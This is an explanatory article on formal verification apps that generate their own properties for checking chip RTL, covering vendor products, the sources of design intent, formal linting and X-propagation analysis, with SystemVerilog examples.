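# Formal verification apps that generate their own properties

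## What formal apps are and where their properties come from

A formal app is a program that checks a digital chip design by generating precise statements about the design and then trying to prove them. It works on the design's source code, before the chip is manufactured. The main suppliers are Cadence (the Jasper apps), Synopsys (VC Formal) and Siemens (the Questa line). All three also sell general-purpose tools for formal verification, which checks designs by mathematical proof rather than by the trial runs used in simulation. Users of a general-purpose tool have to describe in a special notation what the design should do, whereas an app writes those statements itself for one narrow kind of problem, such as array indexes that run out of range or control registers that start with the wrong value.

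When errors reach silicon, the company has to pay for new masks and another production run. Such errors are common. Siemens' *Questa One SFV* (2025), a set of product slides, cites a 2024 industry survey in which only one project in seven got working chips on the first attempt.

The apps are also relevant to a proposal to confine an AI to a technical domain and tell it as little as possible about people, because such an AI would need tasks whose results a machine can check. If an app can generate the checks for a task, a skilled person might not need to write its specification.

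### Registers, clocks and state

Designers describe a digital chip in register-transfer-level code, or RTL, usually written in Verilog, SystemVerilog or VHDL. RTL looks like a computer program, but it describes hardware whose parts all work at once. The clock is a signal that alternates between 0 and 1, and each change from 0 to 1 is a rising edge. A register is a small memory, one or more bits wide, that takes a new value on each rising edge and holds it until the next. The logic between the registers computes the new values from the old values and the inputs. The values of all the registers at one moment are the design's state, and reset is the signal that forces registers to known starting values.

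A few lines of SystemVerilog are enough for an example:

```systemverilog
logic [7:0] store [0:46];     // 47 entries, numbered 0 to 46
logic [5:0] idx;              // 6-bit register, holds 0 to 63

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst || clear) idx <= 0;
  else if (advance) idx <= idx + 1;

assign data_out = store[idx];
```

The register `idx` selects which entry of `store` appears at the output. On each clock edge it returns to 0 if `rst` or `clear` is high, goes up by one if `advance` is high, and otherwise keeps its value. Nothing here stops it at 46, so its six bits can count up to 63. Reading entry 50 gives an unknown value in simulation and, in the real chip, a value that depends on the wiring.

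### Properties and engines

A property is a precise statement about a design's signals over time. Engineers use properties in three ways, and SystemVerilog has a keyword for each:

```systemverilog
a_range: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
           idx <= 46);
m_stop:  assume property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
           idx == 46 |-> !advance);
c_last:  cover property  (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
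           idx == 46);
```

An assertion is a condition that must always hold, here that the index never passes the end of the store. An assumption is a condition on the inputs that the tool takes as given, here that the surrounding circuitry never raises `advance` while the index is 46. (The arrow `|->` means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true too.) A cover property is used to check whether a situation can occur, such as the index reaching the last entry. The remaining text makes the tool check at each rising clock edge and ignore the time when reset is active.

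Simulation would test the assertion by feeding in values for `clear` and `advance` and watching `idx`. Suppose a random test sets each input by a coin toss every cycle. Of the cycles in which at least one input is high, two-thirds clear the index and one-third advance it. The index passes the end of the store only if 47 advances occur without a clear, and the probability of that on any one attempt is 1 in 3<sup>47</sup>, or roughly 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. An engineer who suspects the fault can write a directed test and find it at once, but faults that nobody suspects are harder to find.

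A formal engine is a program that searches all the reachable behaviour of a design. *Formal Sign off methodology for IP blocks*, a conference paper, describes the method as converting the design, the assumptions and the assertions into equations and computing all possible sequences of states. In Siemens' *Questa Formal Verification* the search runs breadth first. It covers every state the design can be in one cycle after reset, then every state after two cycles, and so on. In the example, the reachable values after *k* cycles are 0 to *k*, until *k* reaches 47. The engine then stops and reports a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks the assertion. Here it is 47 cycles with `advance` high and `clear` low, and no shorter one exists.

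With the assumption `m_stop`, the result changes to proved. The proof is by induction. After reset the index is 0, which is in range. If the index is in range in one cycle, then in the next it is 0, unchanged, or one higher, and it can increase only from 45 or below. It therefore always stays in range, and the engine does not need to try ever longer sequences.

Real blocks are harder. A block with 300 register bits has 2<sup>300</sup> conceivable states, a number with 91 digits. Engines handle large sets of states as single formulas, but they often run out of time or memory. The result is then inconclusive: the engine found no violation up to some number of clock cycles but did not complete a proof. Engineers also call this a bounded proof. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, an article about a processor core, calls bounded proofs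 more common than unbounded ones, which hold for all possible executions. A bounded proof can miss a violation that occurs after the last cycle checked, as it would have if the search on the index had stopped at cycle 40.

*AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) presents three properties at Nvidia that show how hard such results can be to resolve. One of them, about the correct order of a linked list, was still inconclusive after 12 hours, at a depth of 35 cycles. An AI agent then proposed 50 "helper" assertions, facts about the design that might make the main proof easier. Twenty-six of them were usable, and with those the engine finished the proof in about two minutes. The same approach increased the depth reached on the other two properties from 30 cycles to 40 and from 37 to 47, but proved neither.

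Two further results need careful interpretation. A vacuous proof succeeds only because the situation the property describes never arises. For example, an assertion might require an error flag to go up whenever `idx` exceeds 46. With `m_stop` in force, the index never exceeds 46, so the engine proves the assertion even if the design has no working error flag. The other result, unreachable, applies to cover properties and means that no sequence of inputs can produce the situation described. If a user mistakenly assumes that `advance` is always low, the range assertion passes because the index never moves, but `c_last` is reported as unreachable, a sign that the assumptions have ruled out the behaviour the user wanted to check.

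Working projects record these outcomes separately. The instructions for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that can be checked with Jasper, describe a report of proven, disproven and any unreachable assertions. Open Secura, whose instructions cover VC Formal, has a script that counts proven, vacuous, covered and failing assertions for each block.

### What an app adds

In a 2012 webinar, written up by Goering (2012) in *Webinar Report*, Cadence engineer Joerg Mueller defined a formal app as a well-documented capability or method for one valuable problem that formal methods solve more efficiently than simulation, with far less need for the user to write properties because they come generated or ready-made. Apps use the ordinary formal engine. *Formal property verification apps for specific problems*, a chapter of the textbook *Formal Verification*, similarly treats apps as general property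 checking with a narrower focus.

The procedure is much alike from one app to the next. The user names the source files, the top module of the design, the clock and the reset; UVE's *JasperGold Formal Verification*, the manual of a script that drives Jasper, has options for such settings. The app reads the RTL and elaborates it, which means that it expands all the nested modules into one model in which every array has a definite size and every signal a definite width. It then searches that model for each place where one of its templates applies. A template is a property with blanks. For array access it might look like this:

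```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge CLOCK) disable iff (RESET) INDEX < SIZE);
```

For the line `store[idx]`, the app fills in `clk`, `rst`, `idx` and 47, which produces the assertion `a_range` in slightly different words. A design with two hundred array reads gets two hundred such assertions. The app passes them to the engine and reports the results, with a waveform of signal values for each counterexample.

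The engine separates an app from a lint tool, which looks for suspicious patterns in the text of the code. *16 Formal Apps that make Formal easy for us non-Formal engineers* (Hogan, 2016) gives the example of an array of 47 elements whose index variable can hold values past the end of the array. A lint tool flags the indexing as a possible error. The app reports it only if the index can go out of range while the design runs, so the designer has far fewer false reports to sort through.

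The small example shows that an app may still need input from the user. If the neighbouring block always stops raising `advance` in time, the counterexample will never occur. The app cannot determine this because it has only the RTL of this block, so the user has to either supply `m_stop` or record a waiver, which is a decision to ignore the report.

Checking hand-written properties takes much more work. An engineer reads the specification, extracts rules from it, writes each as a property, adds assumptions that describe legal inputs, and often has to help the proof finish. Cadence's *Jasper Superlint App* describes writing assertions as very time-consuming even for experts. Cadence has a product to sell, but users' own figures are consistent with this. In the slides of Chen and colleagues, Ghaith Bany Hamad of Nvidia says a formal engineer spends a quarter of their time writing code, another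 quarter debugging and 15% planning what to check. Hanna (2015), in *Democratization of Formal Verification with Collective Intelligence*, says new users have to learn to turn a specification into properties, develop proper constraints and manage complexity. An app writes the properties for its own class of problem, but the user is still responsible for the constraints, and a generated property can end inconclusive just like any other.

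In return for the extra work, the engineer can state what the design is meant to do. Chen and colleagues show a sample property that, in words, means "if there is at least one request, there should be at least one grant". An app can find the request and grant signals in the RTL, but it can't determine from the RTL that a request should lead to a grant. Somebody decided that, and the decision may appear only in the logic under test, which could implement it incorrectly.

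### Three sources of intent

Every property therefore needs a source of intent, which is assumed to be correct and used to check the design. Siemens says the properties of the Questa apps come from "automatic RTL design analysis" together with a high-level specification of design intent. All apps analyze the RTL, but they fall into three groups according to what they use as the specification.

Some apps rely on general rules that any design should obey. No array index should run past its array, no sum should overflow the register that receives it, and no state machine (a circuit that steps through a fixed set of named states) should get stuck. Cadence lists such checks for Superlint, along with checks for dead code and bus contention (two parts of the chip driving the same wire at once). It says that the app derives them from the RTL. Siemens' *Questa Inspect* runs mostly the same checks.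 These rules are general enough that the vendor can write them once for all customers, but a design can obey all of them and still compute the wrong answer.

Apps that check registers and connections get the intended behavior from tables that people write. A register map is a machine-readable list of the registers that software can read and write, with their addresses, fields, reset values and access rules. It usually comes as a CSV file (a plain-text table) or in IP-XACT, a standard XML format for describing chip blocks. Siemens' *Questa Check Register* describes an app that reads the RTL and the register description, creates the assertions and verifies them. Cadence's *Jasper CSR App* likewise generates its checks from the definition table.

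It would be a mistake to think that such an app works out the correct behaviour from the structure of the design. Say that the map gives a control register the reset value 1. The generated property would be something like this:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) $fell(rst) |-> ctrl == 8'h01);
```

This property requires `ctrl` to hold 1 when reset ends. If the RTL resets the register to 0, the engine finds a counterexample. Nothing in the RTL itself marks the 0 as wrong. An app that also took the expected value from the RTL would compare the design with itself, and every check would pass. The check can find this fault only because the expected value comes from the table, and any error in the table becomes an error in the property.

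The same holds for a connection table, a list of which signals should be joined and under what conditions. Two blocks may have ports of the same width and similar names, but whether a wire should run between them depends on what the architect wanted. Writing the table also takes work. In *How do I create a basic connectivity csv?*, a first-time Jasper user, bdean, wanted to prove that two blocks on a chip were connected, learned from the user guide that the app expects a connectivity map, and had "no idea how to construct one". Cadence's *Jasper CONN App* says that creating the definition can be tedious and error-prone. The app can instead extract the table from a design that the user already trusts and check later revisions against that table, in which case the intent comes from the trusted design.

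Properties can also come directly from another version of the design. In sequential equivalence checking, the user supplies two RTL models and the engine tries to prove that they behave alike. Feng, Chen and Li, in *Sequential Equivalence Check beyond Clock Gating Verification*, call two designs sequentially equivalent if, from valid initial states and given the same inputs, they produce the same output on every clock cycle. Their internal registers may differ. The generated property is simply that the old output equals the new output. It requires no knowledge of what the circuit does, so it suits changes that should not alter behaviour, such as clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock of idle registers. Siemens' *Questa Equivalent RTL* labels the two inputs "specification" and "implementation". The old version does act as the specification, so a bug in it counts as correct behaviour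 in the new one.

A few apps are harder to classify. Protocol checkers come with ready-made properties for published standards such as ARM's AMBA bus, so people still wrote down the intent, but they did it in advance and for all users. Security apps check that secret data cannot leak, but someone must first specify which data is secret and where it must not go. Others, including Jasper's Behavioral Property Synthesis, infer properties from the recorded behaviour of simulation runs. Hogan cautions that if the design or the simulation results are wrong, the generated assertions may be wrong too.

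### The main products

The table lists the apps that check for each kind of problem, using the names in Cadence's *Jasper RTL Apps*, Synopsys' *Leading Formal Innovations* and the Siemens product pages. All the apps need the RTL, the clock and reset, and any assumptions about legal inputs, so the last column leaves these out.

| Problem | Cadence Jasper | Synopsys VC Formal | Siemens Questa | Source of intent | What a person must still supply |
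|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common coding errors | Superlint | Automatic Extracted Properties (AEP) | Inspect | General rules | Nothing further |
| Unknown values (X) | X-Propagation Verification (XPROP) | Formal X-Propagation Verification (FXP) | Check X | General rule: no unknown value where it can do harm | Sources and targets to check (Jasper); initialization sequence (Questa) |
| Software-visible registers | Control and Status Register (CSR) | Formal Register Verification (FRV) | Check Register | Table | Register map |
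| Wiring between blocks | Connectivity Verification (CONN) | Connectivity Checking (CC) | Check Connect | Table, or a trusted earlier design | Connection table |
| Code that nothing can reach | Coverage Unreachability (UNR) | Formal Coverage Analyzer (FCA) | Increase Coverage | General rule: code should be reachable | Coverage results from simulation |
| Changes that should not alter behaviour | Sequential Equivalence Checking (SEC) | Sequential Equivalence Checking (SEQ) | Equivalent RTL | Another version of the design | A trusted version of the RTL |

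The row on unreachable code differs slightly in kind from the others. Cadence's *Jasper UNR App* starts from the lines and conditions that simulation has not exercised and generates a check for each of whether any input can reach it. If none can, a person must decide whether the team can stop writing tests for it or whether the result exposes a bug.

The vendors in the rows on unknown values also ask for different inputs. Cadence's *Jasper XPROP App* has a wizard where the user chooses where unknown values may start and where they must not reach, while Siemens' *Questa Check X* takes a specification of the steps that bring the chip out of power-up. The user can provide either input without a property language but has to know the design.

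### How the apps came about

Hogan credits Real Intent with the first formal app. The company started with property checking and in 2007 announced an automatic checker for clock-domain crossings, the places where a signal passes between parts of a chip that run on different clocks. He credits Jasper, then an independent company, with making the word "app" popular. Hogan was an investor in OneSpin, a competing vendor, and sat on its board. His chronology conflicts with Cadence's. In the webinar that Goering reported, Mueller called connectivity checking the oldest app and said it had been in production since 2005. The two accounts may differ because they define "app" differently, since vendors were selling such checks before they had a common name for them.

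By 2012 the range of apps already resembled today's. A Jasper presentation by Jobstmann (2012) lists connectivity, register and unknown-value checks alongside ordinary property verification. That November, Mentor Graphics, whose products later became Siemens' Questa line, added CoverCheck. EEJournal's *Using Formal to Help Simulation* (2012) describes it as finding unreachable code and a path to code that is hard to reach. Cadence bought Jasper in 2014. Mentor released its equivalence app, Questa SLEC, in 2017, and EEJournal (2017) lists its uses as checking manual clock gating, bug fixes and other late changes, and the safety mechanisms that the automotive standard ISO 26262 calls for.

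Since then, vendors have been combining the apps and adding AI. Siemens merged 20 older products into Questa One SFV in 2025, though it still sells the separate Questa apps. Cadence (2026) announced AI agents that run Jasper in automated verification work, and SemiWiki's *Siemens Reveals Agentic Questa* reports that Siemens now lets outside agents, as well as its own, use Questa One's functions.

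## Checking code for errors that no design should contain

Three of the apps work from the RTL and a list of general rules, with no table or second design: Siemens' Questa Inspect, Synopsys' Automatic Extracted Properties (AEP) and Cadence's Superlint. Many engineers know the Siemens app by its older name, AutoCheck, and Siemens' *How to Compile and Run Questa Inspect Analysis* (2024) uses both names. *Bridging the Gap* (Raheja, Gupta and Migliorin, 2025), a set of Synopsys slides, calls AEP the easiest of the company's apps to adopt. A diagram in the slides shows AEP taking two inputs, the design and its constraints, which are assumptions about the design's legal inputs. Users tend to have trouble with the constraints.

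### The rules and their properties

The vendors' lists of rules overlap heavily. The table covers the main rules that Synopsys names for AEP and a check for stuck state machines, which all three apps perform. It leaves out the clock and reset text around each property.

| Rule | Code that triggers the check | Condition that must always hold |
|---|---|---|
| Array index in bounds | `mem[idx]`, where `mem` has 48 entries | `idx < 48` |
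| No arithmetic overflow | `sum <= a + b`, where `sum` has 8 bits | `a + b < 256` |
| No conflicting drivers | A wire that three blocks can drive | `$onehot0({en1, en2, en3})` |
| No simultaneous set and reset | A register with both a set and a reset input | `!(set && clr)` |
| Full case | `unique case (1'b1)` with branches `c1` and `c2` | `{c1, c2} != 0` |
| Parallel case | The same statement | `$onehot0({c1, c2})` |
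| No stuck state | A state machine with a state `WAIT` | `s_eventually (state != WAIT)` |

The function `$onehot0` is true when at most one of the listed bits is 1. The operator `s_eventually` requires its condition to become true sooner or later.

An overflow check has to compute the sum with extra bits, because an 8-bit result is always below 256, even when the sum overflows. *What Can Formal Do For Me?* (Smith, 2023) shows such a check for a line that adds an 8-bit address to a 4-bit running sum. The generated property requires the full total to stay below 16, so that it fits in 4 bits.

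The rule on drivers applies to wires shared by several blocks. Each block has an enable signal and should disconnect from the wire when that signal is low. If two blocks drive the wire with opposite values at once, they pull its voltage in opposite directions. A related check reports a wire that nothing drives.

The two case rules concern case statements, which choose among several branches. Designers can add instructions for the synthesis tool, the program that turns RTL into logic gates. With "full case", the designer promises that some branch always applies, and with "parallel case", that no two apply at once. The tool then leaves out the logic for the situations the promise excludes. OneSpin's *Operational checks for standard coding problems* explains that these instructions have no effect on simulation, so if a promise is false, the chip can behave differently from the simulated design.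 The SystemVerilog keyword `unique` expresses both promises and requires the simulator to warn of a violation, but the warning appears only if a test causes one. For these two rules, the RTL therefore records a little of the designer's intent.

A state machine is in deadlock when it enters a state it can never leave. In livelock, it keeps moving among a few states but can't get back to the others. The apps also check for dead code and reachable assignments of X, though there are separate apps for each of these.

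### A worked example

Suppose a block stores 48 coefficients and selects one with a 6-bit index. Six bits can represent 64 values, so 16 of them are illegal.

```systemverilog
logic [7:0] coeff [0:47];     // 48 entries, numbered 0 to 47
logic [5:0] idx;              // holds 0 to 63

assign data_out = coeff[idx];
```

From the last line and the size of the array, the app generates this property:

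```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) idx < 48);
```

Whether it holds depends on the code that sets `idx`. In the first version of the block, the index comes from a counter that wraps at 47:

```systemverilog
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)          idx <= 0;
  else if (advance) idx <= (idx == 47) ? 0 : idx + 1;
```

The engine proves the property, again by induction. From 47 the index can only stay or return to 0, so a legal index never leads to an illegal one. If the designer had typed `idx == 48` by mistake, the engine would report a counterexample in which the index reaches 48 after 48 advances from reset.

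In the second version, another part of the chip loads the index over a bus:

```systemverilog
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)       idx <= 0;
  else if (load) idx <= bus_data[5:0];
```

The engine refutes the property almost at once. It sets `load` to 1 and the six bus bits to 48, and on the next clock edge the index is out of range. Random simulation would probably find this too, since a quarter of all six-bit values are illegal, but a simulation whose tests send only legal values never would.

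The designer now has to decide whether the counterexample can happen in the finished chip. If it can, the design needs a fix, such as ignoring any load of 48 or more, and the engine can then prove the property with no assumption about the bus. If the sender never produces such a value, the user can add that as an assumption:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
         load |-> bus_data[5:0] < 48);
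```

The proof then succeeds, but it holds only if the assumption is true. When the sender is another hardware block, an engineer can turn the assumption into an assertion and prove it on that block. When the sender is software, nothing in the RTL prevents a faulty program from writing 50.

A passing check is also weak evidence that the index is correct. A counter that wrapped at 45 would satisfy the property but never read the last two coefficients.

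### How the apps differ from lint

A lint tool would issue the same warning for the correct counter, the mistyped counter and the bus, because all three have the same index width and array size.

Many lint warnings are harmless. Semiconductor Engineering's *Taming Lint With Formal* gives the example of a 5-bit counter whose value goes to a 4-bit output, which lint reports as a width mismatch. The counter stops at 8 (the article says 7), which fits in four bits, so the mismatch does no damage and a formal engine can dismiss the warning. *LintLLM* (2025), which proposes language models as an alternative, also says that commercial lint tools tend to report code that is not defective.

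Engineers can also run lint first and then use formal analysis to check its warnings. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026), a team searching for security flaws started with Synopsys' SpyGlass lint tool. Most warnings were not vulnerabilities by themselves, so the team inspected the RTL behind each one and, where possible, confirmed it by simulation or formal verification. Siemens' Lint Confirm function automates part of that work by running formal checks to see whether a lint issue is real.

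Lint is still much faster than formal linting. A user quoted in DeepChip's *One user's quickie eval of Real Intent AutoFormal and Ascent Lint* (2017) ran one lint tool on a design of 4 million gates in about five minutes. DeepChip's later roundup, *Real Intent's AutoFormal *formal* linting makes Best of 2019 #3d* (2020), gives 11 to 15 hours for Superlint, AutoCheck and a Synopsys formal linter on blocks of at most 800,000 gates. Both pages rely on anonymous users and the figures are old, but the gap is very large.

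Lint can also catch mistakes that violate none of the rules in the table. *Accelerating and Improving FPGA Design Reviews Using Analysis Tools* describes a designer who wants the value 4 but writes `8 >> b >> c`, with `b` equal to 2 and `c` equal to 1. The operator `>>` shifts a number to the right, halving it for each place. Verilog evaluates the shifts from left to right and produces 1, while `8 >> (b >> c)` would produce 4. A lint rule on missing parentheses flags the line. A formal app with only general rules reports nothing, because 1 is a legal value.

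Bloom goes further in *Just do it!*, arguing that users should not care which method a tool uses. He is the chief technical officer of Blue Pearl Software, which sells lint tools. One of his examples is a state machine with a state 3 that no line of code assigns. A simple structural search finds that fault and is less likely than a formal engine to end with "could not prove". Bloom accepts that some checks need formal analysis, such as whether two drivers can be active at once when the conditions controlling them are spread through a module. The array example is similar, because the answer depends on the values a register can reach.

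### Setting up a run

The user first chooses which rules to enable. The overflow rule is the most awkward, because designers often rely on overflow. An 8-bit timer that counts up to 255 and starts again at 0 is working as intended, but the generated property requires `count + 1` to stay below 256, so the engine reports the wraparound as a violation. The line `total <= total + sample` has much the same form, but if `total` holds a sum of sensor readings, wraparound makes the result wrong. The app can't tell from the code which wraparound is intended. Switching off the rule removes the real reports along with the false ones, so it is safer to keep it on for blocks that do arithmetic and waive the reports on counters one by one.

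Most other false failures come from input values that the surrounding circuitry never produces. An engineer quoted in DeepChip's *Users say Jasper's 200K register block signoff is Best of 2020 #4b* (2021) warns that a poorly constrained run leads to unexpected failures and that avoiding them takes expertise. *Enabling high quality design sign-off with Jasper structural and auto formal checks* describes how Haridas, Rastogi and Timmapur handled this at Intel. They began with no constraints on the inputs. Each time they found a false failure, they added an assumption to exclude the behaviour that caused it, then reran the proofs.

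State machines are particularly prone to this. Suppose a machine stays in `WAIT` until a neighbour sends a grant. With free inputs, the engine can consider a case where the grant never arrives, so the check from the table fails although the machine has no fault. The user can add an assumption that every request eventually receives a grant, but must then confirm that the neighbour behaves that way.

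For a single odd report, a waiver is usually less risky than an assumption. The waiver hides only that report, but a wrong assumption can hide real errors elsewhere in the block because it applies to every property in the run.

In the Cadence white paper *Choosing the Right Superlinting Technology for Early RTL Code Signoff*, Hardee says that users may waive violations that don't affect the intended implementation. A user could waive an out-of-range read, for example, if the next block always discards the result. Some generated properties already allow for such cases. Smith shows one for an array write that requires a legal address only in cycles when the write signal is high. But if the RTL reads the array in every cycle and discards some results later, the app may report a harmless read, and someone has to trace where the value goes.

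According to Semiconductor Engineering, users under time pressure often waive lint violations without really understanding the risk. Cadence says that Superlint keeps its waivers for later runs, which saves engineers from reviewing the same report twice. But if a later revision starts using the value that the old design discarded, the waiver still hides the report. A written reason beside each waiver at least lets a reviewer notice when that reason no longer applies.

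### Results from users

The most detailed published account comes from Cypress Semiconductor. *Using Formal Applications to Create Pristine IPs*, by Burns, Crutchfield and colleagues, describes running AutoCheck on a reusable block that the company already considered proven. The run took about 72 minutes and evaluated 424,866 checks, of which 11,017 produced a finding. The findings included no major issues that the engineers did not already understand.

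Uninitialized registers made up 9,067 of the findings, unreachable code made up 1,690, and everything else made up 260. The app reported every register it checked for initialization, which suggests a problem with how the run handled reset more than it suggests 9,067 separate faults, although the paper gives no cause.

The rules in the table above played only a small part in the run. Burns and colleagues had switched off both overflow rules, and the app found no full or parallel case statements to check. It checked 489 array indexes and found none out of range. It ran 388 checks each for deadlock and livelock, none of which failed. The only failures under these rules were on the design's two shared buses, where the app reported multiple drivers, conflicting values and periods with no driver.

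At Intel, Haridas and colleagues used Superlint on blocks still under development, which had more errors to find. They report two bugs from the structural checks, as well as dead code and several deadlocks, two of which would have been hard to reach in simulation. One case involved an older state machine to which the team had added error handling. The machine hung if a pointer was above 5 on the clock cycle when a transfer restarted, and the existing simulation tests had missed this.

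The engine couldn't complete the original deadlock check, which required the machine to leave its state at some unspecified time. The team replaced it with a check that had a time limit. In simplified form, the two were:

```systemverilog
state == 8 |=> ##[0:$]   state != 8    // leaves at some time
state == 8 |=> ##[0:100] state != 8    // leaves within about 100 cycles
```

The second version quickly produced a counterexample, which Haridas and colleagues took as proof that the hang was real. It shows only that the machine can stay in state 8 for about 100 cycles. A slow machine that works correctly might also do that, so somebody still has to examine the waveform. After the fix, the engine proved the same property, which is stronger evidence because a machine that always leaves state 8 within 100 cycles can't hang there.

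Neither paper gives a false-alarm rate. The nearest figures are in DeepChip's 2020 roundup, which lists a "signal to noise" of 40% to 80% for Superlint, AutoCheck and the Synopsys tool, and 80% to 97% for a competing product from Real Intent. If the term means the share of reports that point to real problems, 20% to 60% of the reports from the first three tools would be false alarms. However, the roundup doesn't define the term, and its user comments all praise Real Intent's product.

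Even a well-defined rate would depend on how a tool counts errors. When one user in the roundup compared two tools on the same checks, Real Intent's tool listed one error and nine consequences of it, while the rival tool listed ten errors. In the 2017 evaluation on DeepChip, a fault in a module that the design used five times appeared as one failure and four duplicates. That user had run Real Intent's formal tool on 200,000 lines of Verilog for a network controller, and it found a few bugs that simulation had missed, which the user described as "nothing big".

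## Tracing unknown values through a design

An app that checks general coding rules reports an out-of-range array read at the line where it happens. In simulation, that read returns an unknown value, which may have no effect on the rest of the design or may affect it many clock cycles later. Cadence's XPROP, Synopsys' FXP and Siemens' Questa Check X follow unknown values through the logic to find the ones that matter.

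Simulators write an unknown bit as X, which Sutherland, in *I'm Still In Love With My X!*, describes as a sign that the simulator cannot predict the value in silicon. A real register holds 0 or 1, but nobody can predict which, and the value may differ between two chips of the same design or two power-ups of the same chip.

### Where unknown values come from

The most common source of unknown values is a register without a reset. In simulation, each of its bits is X until a known value arrives. Designers often omit the reset deliberately because such registers are often smaller, use less power and can run faster, as Siemens' *Reducing Area and Power Consumption while Increasing Performance with Formal-based ‘X’ Verification* (2020) explains. This usually works for registers that carry data, since the first real data overwrites the unknown contents, but it is riskier for registers that control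 other logic. In *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs*, Zhao, Yan and Feng describe a less obvious case from their work at the chip company Broadcom, in which a register's reset takes effect only on a clock edge but the clock is not running during reset.

Undriven signals are another source of unknown values. If a designer leaves a module's input unconnected, its voltage floats and the logic behind it may read 0 or 1. The Verilog standard also requires an out-of-range array read to return X in every bit.

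Designers also write X into the code themselves, as in this selection among three inputs:

```systemverilog
case (sel)
  2'b01:   y = a;
  2'b10:   y = b;
  2'b11:   y = c;
  default: y = 'x;      // sel should never be 00
endcase
```

A synthesis tool treats the last branch as "don't care" and may choose whichever value gives the smallest circuit, while a simulator treats `y` as unknown. The two interpretations conflict only if `sel` can be 00 while the chip is running.

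Low-power chips add another source of unknown values because they switch off idle blocks. The simulator sets every signal in such a block to X until power returns, and registers without a reset stay unknown after that. Isolation cells hold the block's outputs at fixed values while it is off, so a missing cell lets unknown values into logic that is still working. A separate file from the RTL describes the power scheme, and Zhao and colleagues list their formal tool's failure to account for it as a major shortcoming.

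### X-optimism and X-pessimism

Verilog's rules for handling X don't always match the behaviour of silicon. A two-way selection shows both kinds of mismatch:

```systemverilog
always_comb
  if (sel) y = a;
  else     y = b;
```

Suppose `sel` is unknown, `a` is 1 and `b` is 0. Verilog takes the first branch only when the condition is known to be true, so the simulator takes the `else` branch and sets `y` to 0. In silicon, `sel` might be 1, and then `y` is 1. When simulation gives a definite value where the silicon value is unpredictable, it is called X-optimism.

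Now suppose that synthesis builds the same selection, a multiplexer, from separate gates:

```systemverilog
assign y = (a & sel) | (b & ~sel);
```

Let `a` and `b` both be 1. With `sel` unknown, each half of the expression is X, and so is the result. In silicon either `sel` or its inverse must be 1, so `y` is always 1. This is X-pessimism: simulation gives X where the silicon value is certain. Sutherland compares all four combinations of `a` and `b` when `sel` is unknown:

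| `a` | `b` | `if` statement in simulation | Separate gates in simulation | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |

Sutherland uses "optimism" for any operation that turns an X into a 0 or 1, even when the result is correct, as when 0 AND X gives 0. Zhao and colleagues use the term in a narrower sense, which is more common.

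X-pessimism mostly wastes engineers' time investigating unknown values that the chip would never have, but X-optimism can hide faults. Sutherland gives the example of a program counter that loads a new value when its input `loadN` is 0 and otherwise counts up. A designer who doesn't need the load function leaves `loadN` unconnected. In simulation, the unknown value leads to the `else` branch and the counter counts correctly. In silicon, the floating input may read as 0, and the counter then loads an unpredictable value on every clock edge.

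Teams can look for such faults by simulating the synthesized gates instead of the RTL, but these simulations are so slow that most teams run only a small part of their tests this way. They can also simulate the RTL with random starting values. Zhao and colleagues point out that covering every combination of 32 unreset bits would take about 4 billion runs.

Some simulators have a special mode for the problem. Tech Design Forums' *Catching X-propagation related issues at RTL* describes one that combines the results of both branches and gives X if they differ. *Challenges of VHDL X Propagation Simulations* calls the extra effort of switching on such a mode "very minimal" for a team that already has a simulation set-up. The mode still finds only the faults that the team's tests exercise.

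### Comparing two copies of the design

Formal engines try both 0 and 1 for every unknown bit, as *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003) explains, so they do not need Verilog's rules about X. Each X source becomes a free variable that can take any value. An unreset register gets a free starting value, and an out-of-range read gets a new free value each time it occurs.

If an engineer has written an assertion about the design's function, the engine looks for values of these variables that violate it. An app has no such assertion, so it needs a property that makes sense for any design. Comparing two runs with the same inputs can reveal whether a signal depends on the unknown values. A single run can't show this, because every signal in it is either 0 or 1.

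Nordstrom (2016), in *Comparing your design to itself*, describes how to do this with Synopsys' sequential equivalence checker. Instead of two different designs, the user loads the same design twice. Both copies receive the same inputs, but the engine may choose different values for their X sources. For an observation point *p*, the property is:

*p*(*i*, *x*, *t*) = *p*(*i*, *x′*, *t*)

This must hold for every input sequence *i*, every pair of choices *x* and *x′* for the unknown values, and every clock cycle *t* after reset. In SystemVerilog, with the suffixes 1 and 2 for the two copies, it becomes:

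```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) in_1 == in_2);
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) y_1 == y_2);
```

When `a` is 1 and `b` is 0 in the two-way selection, the engine sets `sel` to 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second. The outputs are then 1 and 0, so the assertion fails. When `a` and `b` are both 1, the outputs agree whatever the value of `sel` in each copy. The check gives the right answer in both cases, which neither form of simulation did.

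The property requires only that the two copies agree, so a register that resets to the wrong value passes the check.

The other common method keeps one copy of the design and adds a second bit to each signal to record whether its value is known. YosysHQ's *xprop*, the documentation for an open-source tool, describes a version in which a bit with the suffix `_x` is 1 when the signal is unknown, and a bit with the suffix `_d` holds the value when it is known. When a signal is unknown, its `_d` bit is 0. For an AND gate, the logic could be:

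```systemverilog
// Encodes y = a & b
assign y_d = a_d & b_d;
assign y_x = (a_x & b_x) | (a_x & b_d) | (b_x & a_d);

assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) !y_x);
```

The output of a two-input AND gate is unknown if both inputs are unknown, or if one is unknown and the other is 1. If either input is 0, the output is 0.

This method shows the path of an X in a single set of waveforms, but it can be pessimistic. In the multiplexer made of gates, it marks both `sel` and `~sel` as unknown and doesn't record that they are opposites. With `a` and `b` both 1, the assertion fails even though the output is certain. *Accurate X-Propagation for Test Applications by SAT-Based Reasoning* describes the same weakness in simulations that use this kind of logic, which find false paths for X as well as the true ones. A proof by this method is therefore trustworthy, but a failure may be a false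 alarm.

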